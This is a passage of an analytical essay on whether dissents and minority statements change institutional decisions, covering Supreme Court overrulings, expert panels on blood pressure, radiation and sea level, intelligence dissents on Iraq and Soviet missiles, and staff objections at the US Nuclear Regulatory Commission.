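*Precedent and Bargaining on the U.S. Supreme Court* (Cape and Kastellec, 2026) provides good evidence for part of this account. Cape and Kastellec estimated the ideological position of precedents and compared it with the Court's position in later years, from 1953 to 2023. The further a precedent was from the Court's later position, the more likely the Court was to limit, distinguish or overrule it. Estimates based on the views of the middle member of the original majority predicted later treatment best, while those based on the views of the justice who wrote the opinion predicted it poorly. Because negative treatment usually stops short of overruling,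 this is better evidence of how precedents are weakened than of how they are overruled.

Benjamin and Desmarais found no detectable link between ideological distance and overruling, but they averaged the distance over all the years up to 2008, which could easily have hidden a short period with a hostile majority. They also found that the Court was less likely to overrule a decision when more of the justices in the original majority were still serving. When the average share remaining was ten percentage points higher, the chance of an overruling was about a quarter lower.

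A better test is to find reversals that new justices could not have achieved by themselves. In *Minersville School District v. Gobitis* (1940), the Court let public schools expel Jehovah's Witnesses who refused to salute the flag. Only Justice Harlan Fiske Stone dissented. Two years later, in a different case, three members of the majority said they now thought *Gobitis* was wrong. A lower court in West Virginia noticed and declined to follow the precedent. In 1943 the Supreme Court overruled *Gobitis* by six votes to three. The six were Stone, two new justices, and the three who had changed their minds, without whom Stone's side would have lost.

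Those three justices may have changed their minds for reasons other than Stone's dissent. After *Gobitis*, newspapers attacked the decision and mobs attacked Jehovah's Witnesses, which also gave the justices reason to reconsider. It is easier to credit their own announcement with an effect, because it showed that the old rule might no longer have a majority and the lower court relied on it.

Corley, Steigerwalt and Ward conclude in *When Dissents Matter* that careful dissenting arguments can persuade majorities, and that majorities engage most with the dissents that threaten their opinions. They draw on the justices' private papers and data on later opinions. In a study of the Roberts Court, Epstein, Landes and Liptak found that attacks on a precedent by lower courts and lawyers were among the strongest predictors that the justices would depart from it. Some of those critics may have been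 responding to hints from the justices, so their attacks could partly be a result of the Court already moving away from the precedent.

The timing of reversals probably depends mostly on appointments to the Court. Dissents more plausibly influence the rule that replaces the precedent, as when a test O'Connor had proposed in dissent replaced the one in *Roe*. Researchers could test this by comparing new majorities that had an old dissent to draw on with those that did not, and checking how closely the new rule followed the old proposal.

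### Managing without dissents

If dissents do little to bring about reversals, the Court might be better off without them. In 2020, the law professor Suzanna Sherry proposed that Congress ban concurring and dissenting opinions. The Court would issue one unsigned opinion in each case, without revealing how many justices joined it. Sherry argued that justices had become celebrities who play to their fans, and that separate opinions help them do so.

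Hinkle and Nelson's work offers her some support, since it suggests that harsh and unusual language helps a dissent get cited. Of the 37 justices who joined the Court from 1937 onwards, the ten who used the most negative words per dissent all arrived after 1981. Longer dissents could explain part of this pattern, but justices seem to have an incentive to write quotable dissents.

Defenders of dissent reply that the majority would become careless if nobody could criticize it in public. Justice William Brennan argued in the 1980s that dissents hold majorities to account for their reasoning. Ginsburg used to say that Scalia's fierce draft dissent greatly improved her majority opinion in a 1996 case about a military college that refused to admit women. A private memo could have made the same points, but the threat of publication gave her more reason to answer them.

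Hiding the votes would also prevent lawyers from telling a fragile 5–4 precedent from a solid 9–0 one. The lower court in the flag-salute case would not have known that *Gobitis* was vulnerable. A ban might also violate the separation of powers, and the justices themselves would presumably decide that question.

Several European courts already work much as Sherry suggests. The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, deliberates in secret and publishes a single judgment with no dissents or vote counts. One reason is to protect the judges, whose governments nominate them for six-year terms and can decline to nominate them again.

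The European Court of Justice still changes its mind. The German owner of the coffee trademark HAG lost its Belgian rights when Belgium seized enemy property after the Second World War. In 1974 the court held that the trademark's Belgian owner could not use it to block imports of coffee sold under the same name by the German company. In 1990 the court reconsidered that judgment and let each owner block the other's imports. In *Keck* (1993) it narrowed its rules on free trade between member states and said it was departing from earlier decisions.

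These examples show that a court can correct itself without published dissents, but not that it does so as quickly or as often as a court that publishes them. A fair comparison would have to account for large differences in the courts' cases and in how easily legislators can change the law.

The European court also has a partial substitute for dissent. In cases that raise new legal questions, an independent official called an advocate general publishes a reasoned opinion before the judges decide. The judges can reject it, but it stays on the record for later lawyers to use. In the 1990 trademark case, Advocate General Francis Jacobs urged the court to abandon its earlier ruling and to say so clearly, and the court reversed itself. Other institutions could do something similar without exposing any of their members. This would preserve a serious alternative argument in some cases, but outsiders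 still wouldn't learn whether any members were outvoted or what they thought.

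## Minority statements in scientific and intelligence assessments

Later evidence can often show whether a dissenter on an expert panel was right, even if it can't show whether the dissent changed anything. The disagreement might be about how many cancers a dose of radiation causes or whether a country is building a bomb.

A divided panel can print a signed statement from the minority, give a range wide enough to cover everybody's view, or look for wording that everybody accepts. Suppose nine experts think a chemical raises the risk of a disease by about 10%, and a tenth thinks it raises the risk by 50%. If the panel reports a range of 10% to 50%, readers can't tell that nine of the ten estimates were about 10%. All ten could agree to "at least 10%", but that wording omits the higher estimate. A signed statement preserves the estimate, the reasons for it and the fact that only one person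 held it. But one eccentric member may then get as much space as nine colleagues.

### A blood pressure target and the trial that overtook it

In 2003 a US expert panel advised doctors to bring most patients' systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers) below 140. Its successor, JNC 8, relaxed the target to 150 in December 2013 for most people aged 60 and over. The new panel relied on randomised trials, including two from Japan that had found no significant benefit from aiming below 140 in older patients. Few people in either Japanese trial had a heart attack or stroke, so the trials could easily have missed a modest benefit.

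Five of the 17 panel members disagreed and published their reasons a few weeks later. In *Evidence Supporting a Systolic Blood Pressure Goal of Less Than 150 mmHg* (the title refers to the target they opposed), Wright, Fine and colleagues (2014) argued for keeping the target at 140. They thought the evidence for a change was weak and inconsistent, and feared that looser treatment would undo some of the long decline in deaths from stroke and heart disease. They accepted 150 for frail patients over 80.

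The two sides had read the same trials, and they differed mainly about what to do when trials are inconclusive. The majority favored loosening the target from 140 to 150 because it saw no good evidence that the lower target was better. The minority thought that a panel should need as much evidence to loosen a target as to tighten one, and it saw no good evidence that 150 was as safe as 140.

A much larger trial, SPRINT, reported in November 2015. It randomly assigned 9,361 people aged 50 and over, at raised risk of heart disease but without diabetes or a previous stroke, to a systolic blood pressure target below 120 or below 140. The organisers stopped it early, after a median follow-up of 3.3 years, because the group with the lower target was clearly doing better.

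| SPRINT | Target below 120 | Target below 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4,678 | 4,683 |
| Average systolic pressure after one year | 121 | 136 |
| People with a major cardiovascular event | 243 | 319 |
| Deaths from any cause | 155 | 210 |

The lower target also caused more fainting and more acute kidney injury. The review *Hypertension in older adults* notes that the trial included 2,636 people aged 75 or over, and that even frail participants benefited.

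SPRINT supports the dissenters only indirectly, because nobody in it had a target of 150. Its staff also measured blood pressure with automatic devices after patients had rested, which tends to give lower readings than a hurried clinic visit. A Chinese trial called STEP came closer to the disputed question in 2021. It gave 8,511 patients aged 60 to 80 a target of either 110 to 130 or 130 to 150. In the first group, 3.5% had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 4.6% in the second. But the second group's pressure averaged about 135, so STEP also provides little evidence about patients whose doctors leave them near 150.

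Medical organisations interpreted the new evidence differently. In 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association chose a systolic blood pressure target of 130 for nearly everyone, including older people. The American College of Physicians and the American Academy of Family Physicians, The Hospitalist reports, kept 150 that year for most people over 60, with 140 for those at higher risk. The family physicians moved to 140 in 2022. The heart organisations kept 130 when they updated their guideline in 2025.

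The dissent almost certainly did not cause these changes. SPRINT began recruiting in 2010 and finished recruiting nine months before JNC 8 published its report. Jackson Wright, the dissent's lead author, helped to run the trial, but so did Suzanne Oparil, who co-chaired JNC 8 and did not join the dissent. People on both sides were therefore already collecting the evidence that would supersede their argument. The heart organisations had recommended 140 a month before JNC 8 reported, so they did not need the dissent to defend it either.

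The dissent may have mattered more in the two years before SPRINT's results. A doctor who wanted to keep treating a 65-year-old to a target of 140 could point out that nearly a third of the panel agreed. The dissent may have helped by keeping some patients on treatment they would otherwise have lost, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### Two radiation experts who dissented in opposite directions

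The blood pressure dissenters all wanted a lower target. But in the National Research Council's *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (1980), usually called BEIR III, one dissenter thought the committee had understated the risks of radiation, and another thought it had overstated them.

The Environmental Protection Agency had asked for the report to help it set safety limits. Most of the evidence came from people who had received high doses, including survivors of the atomic bombs at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. To estimate the risk from low doses, the committee had to choose a curve and extend it downwards. If *D* is the dose and *a* and *b* are constants, the candidates were:

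- linear: extra cancers = *aD*
- linear-quadratic: extra cancers = *aD* + *bD*²
- quadratic: extra cancers = *bD*²

Suppose all three curves show 1,000 extra cancers per million people at a dose of 100 rads (the unit then in use). Suppose also that the two terms of the linear-quadratic curve are equal at 116 rads, as in one of the committee's fits to the Nagasaki data. The curves then give very different estimates at low doses.

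| Dose | Linear | Linear-quadratic | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rads | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 rads | 100 | 58 | 10 |
| 1 rad | 10 | 5 | 0.1 |

The committee's own estimates differed just as much. Under one method of projecting lifetime risk, a single dose of 10 rads to a million men would cause 1,415 extra cancers on the linear model, 648 on the linear-quadratic and 81 on the quadratic, excluding leukaemia and bone cancer. About 275,000 of the men would get cancer anyway, and chance alone could move that total by several hundred, so it would be hard to tell the models apart even in a study of a million men.

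The committee first released a report in May 1979 that used the linear model for every cancer except leukaemia. The National Academy of Sciences stopped distributing it after learning that many members thought it did not reflect the range of their opinions. Seven members then redrafted the section on cancer risk and made the linear-quadratic model the preferred one.

Edward Radford, the committee's chairman, refused to endorse the new version. In a 28-page statement, he complained that the subcommittee on cancer had voted for the linear model in 1977 and had never met to reverse that vote. He also pointed to new studies that found effects at 10 to 50 rads, and to experiments in which splitting a dose of x-rays made it more likely to turn cells cancerous. His main scientific complaint was that the redrafters had used the leukaemia data to set the shape of the curve for all other cancers, although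 leukaemia appears sooner after exposure and involves different chromosome damage.

Harald Rossi, a radiation physicist, objected that the report still included linear estimates. He predicted that cautious regulators would pick the highest estimate. The Nagasaki bomb had exposed people almost entirely to gamma rays, and he saw no excess of cancer deaths there except at high doses. Hiroshima had more cancer at the same doses, which he attributed to neutrons from a different type of bomb. He concluded that the report exaggerated the danger of gamma rays and probably understated that of neutrons.

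The Academy printed both statements without reviewing or editing them. Its president, Philip Handler, told the Environmental Protection Agency that the delay had been necessary to avoid "the false impression of a clear consensus where none exists". He suggested that the agency use the linear estimates if it wanted to be cautious and the linear-quadratic ones if it wanted the scientists' best judgement.

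Ten years later the next general review, BEIR V, moved towards Radford's position. Its chairman, Upton (1991), reports in *Health Effects of Low-Level Ionizing Radiation* that the committee preferred a linear model for all cancers except leukaemia, as Radford had. It estimated that a brief dose of 100 rads to 10,000 people would eventually cause 885 deaths from cancer. The comparable BEIR III estimates ran from 80 to 500, depending on the dose-response model and the method of projecting risk.

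Later reports did not completely vindicate Radford. BEIR V accepted that spreading a dose over weeks or months might cut the risk by half or more, and it could not rule out that natural background levels of radiation carry no risk. In 2006 another committee kept the linear model for solid cancers but divided its risk estimates for low doses by 1.5.

The National Research Council's *Health Effects of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* explains that a federal committee asked for the review in 1986 because scientists had recalculated the radiation doses of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors and tracked deaths among them through 1985. Rossi's dissent did not prompt the review. The recalculation sharply reduced the estimated neutron dose at Hiroshima, which removed much of the basis for his explanation of the difference between the two cities.

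In 1980, a reader who knew only that two members had dissented could not have told whether to tighten or loosen the safety limits. Voting skew, a measure that works fairly well for central banks, would be about zero if the two dissenters were equally far from the committee on opposite sides, just as it is after a unanimous vote. The written reasons were more useful, because anyone who reread Rossi's statement after the dose estimates changed could see which of his premises had failed.

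### Consensus and the IPCC's sea-level range

Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) do not include signed minority statements. Their authors usually try to agree on a range and on how confident they are in it.

In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out any future acceleration of ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because the IPCC did not think existing models could predict it. It disclosed this next to the numbers, and noted that faster flow could add 10 to 20 centimetres if it increased in step with warming, and that it could not exclude a larger rise. But the previous report had given an upper figure of 88 centimetres, so someone who read only the headline range might have thought the danger had shrunk.

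*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that the IPCC's search for agreement drew attention to the expected outcome, which then stuck in policymakers' minds. It called for a fuller account of the extreme possibilities that a consensus might leave out. Michael Oppenheimer had been a lead author of several IPCC reports (IEEE Spectrum), so the article was close to a minority statement, but it appeared in *Science* rather than in the report itself. A reply the following January called several of the article's claims misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk (summarised in India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report*, 2008).

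Both sides accepted that scientists understood the ice sheets poorly. They disagreed about whether a panel in that position should leave the ice out of its main range and explain why, or give a rough estimate for it. Leaving it out avoids false precision, but people tend to repeat the range without the explanation.

The IPCC later moved towards the critics' position. In 2010 it issued guidance warning authors that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. Its 2013 report included faster ice flow in its projected range for sea-level rise, which increased to 26–82 centimetres for the last two decades of the century. In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range of 63–101 centimetres by 2100 for very high emissions, and separately said it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres. Readers could now see both the main estimate and the outcome that worried a minority, but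 not who held which view.

One article does not deserve all the credit for this. Satellites had measured growing ice losses, and the models had improved. By 2013 a survey of specialists also pointed to a higher rise, and Abraham (2013), in *Experts say the IPCC underestimated future sea level rise*, took it as a sign that the IPCC had been too conservative. Oppenheimer later led the sea-level chapter of a 2019 IPCC report, where he probably had more influence than he did as an outside critic. We will not know for certain whether the 2007 range was too low until the 2090s.

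The IPCC keeps a large record of disagreement by publishing outside reviewers' comments on its drafts, along with the authors' replies. The 2021 report on the physical science drew about 78,000 comments. Anyone can look up whether the authors considered an objection, although few policymakers will.

### How the International AI Safety Report handles disagreement

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led a similar exercise for general-purpose AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated someone to its Expert Advisory Panel.

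The panel that advises Yoshua Bengio, chair of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, has much less power than the governments that approve the IPCC's summaries. The report specifies that panel members "provided technical feedback only" and that the panel endorses no particular policy. The independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content. Where researchers disagree, for example about how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI, the report describes the range of opinion without attributing views to individual panel members.

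This arrangement makes it harder for a government to weaken a finding, but it also means readers cannot tell from a panel member's name in the front of the report whether that person agreed with it. A nominee who thought the report badly underestimated some risk could tell Bengio, but readers might not find out. Publishing the panel's comments with the writers' replies, as the IPCC does with its reviewers' comments, would fix much of this without giving anyone a veto.

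### The dissent on Iraq's nuclear programme

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative joint report, on Iraq's weapons. Most of the agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, but the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) disagreed.

INR thought that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to keep the capability, but it did not see a compelling case that he had restarted a full programme. Much of the argument concerned aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. INR thought they were probably for artillery rockets, and cited the Energy Department's technical experts, the large quantities and Iraq's unusual lack of secrecy about buying them. The Energy Department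 agreed with INR about the tubes but still thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

These objections were fairly visible. The *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) point to INR's view in the first paragraph and explain it in two paragraphs at the end. INR's remark that reports of Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious" was much harder to find, in an annex on page 84.

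Fewer people saw the dissents than saw the conclusion. A week before Congress voted on the war, the CIA released a public version of the estimate. Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the two texts and found striking differences, and the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reported that the public version repeatedly dropped qualifications and dissents. The public version did mention that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but a marked-up copy published by the Australian Parliament shows that even the pointer to INR's view was removed.

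Members of Congress could read the classified version in secure rooms. *The Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past the summary. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, was familiar with the dissents and voted against the war. *National Journal* reported in 2006 that President George W. Bush had received a one-page summary that mentioned the disagreement over the tubes. But an official told reporters in 2003 that Bush and his national security adviser had not read the estimate's footnotes. In January 2003, about three months after INR called the African uranium reports dubious, Bush repeated the claim in his State of the Union address.

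Within the government, a CIA analysis of Iraq's December 2002 weapons declaration also left out INR's dissenting view on uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

After the invasion, investigators found that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. INR was therefore right about the main nuclear question, though it had overestimated what Iraq was still doing. The *Key Judgments* stated flatly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which was also wrong, but no agency dissented. A reader who used the dissents to find the estimate's weak points would have spotted the nuclear error but missed this one.

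In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the estimate's main conclusions "either overstated or were not supported by the underlying intelligence reporting", as quoted in PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004). A law passed that year created a Director of National Intelligence and required a process for alternative analysis, in which analysts test other explanations. New standards in 2007 required analysts to explain their uncertainty and address alternatives. Thomas Fingar, who had been INR's second-in-command in 2002, oversaw analysis for the new director from 2005 to 2008. INR's record on Iraq may have helped him get the job, which would be another way a dissent can have an effect.

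In a 2007 estimate on Iran, most agencies had high confidence that the country had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. The Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the estimates, were only moderately confident that the halt covered the whole programme, and the estimate included their view beside the main judgement. The 2002 estimate on Iraq had treated the Energy Department's view of the aluminium tubes in much the same way, but in 2007 the government published the key judgements with the disagreement still in them.

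### When the Air Force dissented on Soviet missiles

The 1961 estimates of Soviet missiles are a good reason for policymakers not to lean towards the dissenting agency, despite INR's success.

In June 1961 the main estimate was that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. Air Force intelligence thought there were at least 120, while the Army and Navy thought there were only a few. By September, photographs from spy satellites had persuaded most agencies to cut the figure to between 10 and 25, but the Air Force still estimated that there were about 50 and expected 250 by mid-1963. The true number in 1961 was probably below ten.

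The June estimate therefore contained two dissents in opposite directions, one roughly right and the other badly wrong, much as BEIR III later did. Considering the agencies' motives would not have helped much to tell them apart. The Air Force wanted more bombers and missiles, so it had an interest in making the Soviet threat look large, while the Army and Navy were competing with it for money and had an interest in making the threat look small. A policymaker who ignored every self-interested dissent would have ignored the correct one too.

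The correction came from better photographs. Rereading the dissents probably could not have settled the argument, because all the agencies were guessing at what lay in parts of the Soviet Union that nobody had photographed. An agency that always expects the worst will also sometimes be right, and the Air Force's pessimism would have looked better a few years later, when US forecasts of new Soviet missiles were too low for much of the 1960s.

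The Air Force's Cold War dissents had usually made the enemy look stronger, but its dissent in the 2002 Iraq estimate made the threat look smaller. Most agencies thought Iraq was developing drones mainly to spread chemical or biological weapons. The Air Force's intelligence director thought the newest one was too small for that to be its main purpose and was probably for reconnaissance. Investigators later found no evidence that Iraq had meant it for chemical or biological attacks. The Air Force knew a lot about drones and, like an appeals judge who dissents against their usual leanings, was departing from its pattern, so its objection deserved more attention than another warning would have.

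## Staff objections at the US nuclear regulator

The State Department's analysts put their doubts about Iraq's nuclear programme in writing, but nobody had to investigate or answer them. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), managers must consider an engineer's formal objection and give reasons for their decision. If POGO's reviewers were right that such a duty makes dissents more effective, the NRC should be a good place to look for corrections.

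### How the two procedures work

The NRC expects staff with objections to talk to their managers first, and it doesn't require anyone to keep a record of these conversations. If talking fails, staff can object formally.

NRC staff can use the non-concurrence process to object to a draft document. Before the NRC issues a document, managers send it to the people who helped write or review it, and each of them signs to show agreement. Someone who disagrees can file an objection instead, and a manager has to respond to it, but no independent panel reviews it. In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, a review from inside the NRC's Office of Enforcement, Harrison (2018) notes that a manager with a "compelling reason" could issue the document before anyone had finished evaluating the objection. Harrison also thought confidentiality was impractical in this process, presumably because colleagues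 can see who has not signed.

Differing professional opinions are for adopted positions. In a directive, the NRC (2023) opened this procedure to nearly all employees and contractors. It worked as follows:

1. The objector fills in a form explaining what is wrong with the agency's position, what could happen if the agency keeps it, and what the alternatives are. The objector can also suggest members for a review panel and ask the NRC to publish the file at the end.
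2. A programme manager checks that the objection is eligible and may try to settle it informally. If the objector is satisfied and withdraws, the case ends there.
3. A panel, usually of three people, agrees a summary of the issues with the objector, investigates, and writes a report with recommendations. One member normally comes from the objector's list. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from another office, and the panel should if possible exclude anyone who helped to form the disputed position.
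4. The head of the responsible office or region, or a deputy, reads the report and makes a decision. He or she must explain it to the objector and set dates for any follow-up work.
5. An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the executive director for operations, who runs the agency's staff, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. Contractors can't appeal.

The NRC aimed to reach a decision within 135 business days and to settle any appeal within another 77, or about ten months in total. Objectors who wanted to hide their identity could ask a manager to submit the objection for them, but the NRC did not guarantee their anonymity.

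Under the directive, panels had to ignore the objector's qualifications and possible motives. Appeals courts do almost the opposite when they use a dissenting judge's usual leanings to decide whether a case is worth rehearing. The difference makes some sense, because a court needs a quick way to choose among many cases, while an NRC panel will study the argument anyway. Ignoring motives also protects an engineer whom managers regard as a nuisance.

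A bigger weakness is that the person who rules on an objection may run the office that took the disputed position. The panel is fairly independent, but it can only make recommendations. An objector may have to appeal before anyone outside that office can reverse the decision.

### How many objections change a decision?

The NRC has reviewed its procedures for staff objections repeatedly since 1987, but no published review seems to have counted how many objections led the agency to change a decision. The reviews mostly examined how long cases took and whether staff trusted the process.

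The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Office of the Inspector General found in its *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000) that the agency had no accurate list of the formal opinions its staff had filed. The auditors examined files from the previous five years and interviewed 27 employees who had experience with the process. At that time, staff could file a formal opinion only after an informal "differing professional view" had failed.

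Of the 21 interviewees who gave a view on whether the process was effective, 11 said it was not. Only 9 of the 27 interviewees thought the agency had directly addressed their issues, although 18 said they would use the process again. One case had been open for about nine years. In another, the agency had asked a panel member to check his own calculations. The auditors also described a panel that rejected an objection but recommended improvements. The office director agreed with the recommendations, but the division responsible ignored them.

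We can't tell from these interviews how often the agency was wrong, since a person who loses an argument has an obvious reason to think the process failed. The interviews also leave out most people who never filed, though the auditors heard of one employee who felt strongly about an issue but gave up because his supervisor would not give him time to write it down.

The best evidence on whether objections changed decisions comes from NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002), a report by a panel of senior managers and a union representative. The panel read all 47 case files that the agency had processed since 1994, partly to find employees who deserved recognition. It identified 13 whose objections had made a significant contribution. Six had already received enough recognition. The panel recommended awards for two others because their objections had "resulted in changed and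 improved regulatory decisions", and letters of commendation for the remaining five.

At least 2 of the 47 filings, or about 4%, changed a decision. The true share could be much higher, because the panel did not say what happened in the other 11 notable cases. The total of 47 is also uncertain. It consisted of 39 informal views and 8 formal opinions, and some disagreements may appear twice because every formal opinion had to begin as an informal view. But some files may also have been missing, given the state of the records.

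The agency carried out further assessments in 2014 and 2018. Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures from the 2018 assessment, interviews and written comments. People who had filed objections worried mostly about whether the process was effective, while the managers who decided the cases were mostly concerned with how much work it took. Harrison confirmed the complaints about delay using the agency's tracking systems, but those systems had no data for testing the other concerns.

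Harrison's interviewees largely agreed that the NRC would keep the procedures even if no objection ever changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal way to be heard. That may explain why nobody had counted how many objections did change one. They also said that the number of filings can rise or fall for good or bad reasons, so it doesn't measure success. Harrison suggested judging instead whether the participants lived up to the agency's values, but a courteous panel can still reach the wrong answer.

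### Fear of reprisal

In a 1998 survey, 31% of NRC staff thought the process for differing opinions worked properly and 39% were satisfied with it. Auditors in 2000 found, as three earlier reviews had, a strong belief that filing an objection would harm a person's career. A former employee told them that while his case was open, his supervisor had warned him not to be surprised by his next performance evaluation. He took this as a threat and eventually left the agency.

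This is good evidence that staff expected to be penalized for dissent, but not of how often managers penalized it. The NRC completed a study of reprisal in June 2018, and the 2023 directive cites it as one reason for updating the procedure. Under the directive, the Inspector General should try to supply the numbers of reprisal allegations, resulting investigations and substantiated complaints. Those figures would help distinguish fear of retaliation from actual retaliation, although they would miss anyone too frightened to complain.

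### The damaged generator at Palo Verde

A case from Arizona shows why it can be hard to say whether an objection succeeded. On 15 December 2016, one of the two emergency diesel generators for Unit 3 of the Palo Verde nuclear plant failed during a test, and the NRC recorded that the engine threw out large amounts of oil and metal debris. These generators run the reactor's safety equipment if power from the grid fails. The plant's licence allowed the reactor to keep running for 10 days with one generator out of service, but the repair would take much longer.

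The owner asked the NRC for permission to run the reactor without the generator for 21 days, and then for 62. The agency approved the first request in two days and the second in five. The reactor ran without the generator for 57 days (Randazzo, 2017, *Palo Verde Nuclear Plant Still Ran After Backup*, *Arizona Republic*).

Troy Pruett, who oversaw the NRC's inspectors at Palo Verde and other plants in the region, filed a differing professional opinion against each approval. Somebody leaked the documents to Dave Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticises the NRC. *Nuclear Leaks* (Lochbaum, 2017) quotes Pruett's main objection, which concerned an accident in which a cooling pipe breaks, grid power fails and the remaining generator fails too. The damaged generator would normally have powered its safety equipment within 40 seconds. Workers would have had to start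 the substitutes by hand, which Pruett said would take at least 20 minutes. That might be too slow if water was draining out of the reactor.

Pruett could also cite a precedent. In 2015 the owner of the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan asked to run it for up to 65 days with one generator out of service. The NRC's staff asked how the plant would cope with this same combination of failures and told the owner that they intended to refuse. The owner withdrew the request and shut the reactor down.

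The review panel had four members, one of them from Pruett's list. In June 2017 a majority concluded that the NRC had been right to approve the extensions, but the panel also made 18 observations. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) summarises them. The NRC defended its decision that September in a letter to Lochbaum (NRC, 2017).

| Issue | What the panel concluded | How the NRC responded |
|---|---|---|
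| Guidance told staff not to consider outages of more than 14 days | The staff should have explained why they departed from it | Agreed to consider clarifying the guidance |
| D.C. Cook got a different answer | There was no discernible difference between the two requests | Said that they differed in several ways |
| Reasons for the approvals | The first approval lacked documentation in several key areas | Accepted that it could have documented part of its analysis more clearly |
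| The owner's risk analysis | One assumption did not fit NRC guidance, and the analysis needed closer scrutiny | Said that the analysis met its criteria |
| Whether to approve the extensions | A majority supported approval | Kept the decision |

Lochbaum could not understand how the panel had found so many reasons why Pruett was right and still concluded that he was wrong. The two findings are not quite contradictory, since officials can document a reasonable decision badly. Many of the 18 observations were about paperwork and unclear guidance. A few matter more because they bore directly on safety, and correcting the problems they identified could have raised the estimated risk. For instance, the owner's analysis assumed that no other safety equipment would be out of service for testing or maintenance, and the staff did not independently check the owner's risk figures before the first approval.

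The NRC's strongest argument was that its rules did not require the staff to assume that the second generator would fail while the first was under repair. Plants normally have to show that they could survive an accident even if one more piece of safety equipment failed, but the licence suspends that requirement for a limited time during generator repairs. Palo Verde's owner had also found the cause of the breakdown and shown that the other generators did not share it, whereas the owner of D.C. Cook had not. In addition, Palo Verde had brought in three portable generators.

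This answers the legal objection better than the practical one. If the rules suspend a safety requirement briefly, somebody still has to decide how long the suspension can last. The limit at Palo Verde was 72 hours when Unit 3 received its licence in 1987, 10 days from 2006, and 62 days in this case. The NRC accepted in its letter that the real question was how far to allow such extensions.

Pruett's supporters had cited the refusal of D.C. Cook's request to argue that Palo Verde's approval was too lenient. In defending itself, the NRC said that its staff had been mistaken in 2015 to list the combined accident as a ground for that refusal, though their other grounds were sufficient.

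The objections had some effect on the agency's guidance. The day after rejecting them, the director of the responsible office told managers to address the panel's recommendations. NRC's *Action Plan Risk-Informed Decision-Making Operating Reactor Business Line* (2018) included staff training on requests to extend generator outages, revisions to the 14-day guidance, and new guidance on very long one-off extensions and maximum limits. In August 2018 these were still plans. They were also part of a wider effort to use risk estimates more in licensing, which the commissioners had discussed before the panel reported. Clearer guidance could therefore make a 62-day extension easier to justify next time, which Pruett probably did not want.

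The NRC never corrected the approvals, but it accepted some faults in how it had explained them and set out to improve the rules for later cases. No disaster occurred during the 57 days. This does not show which side was right, because the reactor would very likely have avoided a disaster even if Pruett's view of the risk was correct.

*2.206 Petition on Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station, Unit 3* (Mathew, 2017) had challenged the same approvals through a separate procedure, and the NRC rejected it in March. When managers circulated the September letter inside the agency for signature, an R. Mathew, apparently the same person, filed a non-concurrence, but the agency sent the letter anyway.

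The timing of the ruling may have mattered more than anything the panel wrote. The director ruled on 28 June 2017, about six months after Pruett's first objection and more than four months after the 57 days ended. A ruling entirely in Pruett's favor would still have come too late to shut the reactor down.

### The faster process of 2026

In March 2026 the NRC set much shorter targets for both procedures. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) gives the figures.

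| Business days | Before | New target |
|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | 59 | 11–15 |
| Differing professional opinion | 135 (a goal the NRC sometimes missed) | 11–21 |

Staff now use a screening tool to rank objections by their importance for safety, and the NRC puts more resources into the highest-ranked ones. Staff also check whether the agency has already dealt with the same issue. People assigned to an objection now work on it full time until they finish.

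Mike King, the executive director for operations, said that staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or less, out of thousands of decisions, but that each case could cause a long delay. "Many of these issues are not all that safety significant," he told *Nuclear News*. The published files offer some support for his view. NRC's *DPO Case File for DPO-2017-005*, for example, concerns record-keeping in one region. The agency was also under political pressure. The ADVANCE Act required the NRC to keep the effect of differing opinions on its schedules in proportion to their importance for safety, and an executive order called for a more efficient agency. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) had recommended much the same approach.

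The Palo Verde case supports faster decisions. Under the new target, a decision on Pruett's first objection would have been due in January 2017, when the reactor still had at least two weeks to run on one generator. A quick answer could also reduce the dissent penalty, since colleagues have less reason to resent an objection that delays their work by three weeks than one that delays it by six months. But the approvals took two and five days, so the new process would still have been too slow to stop them unless managers had chosen to wait.

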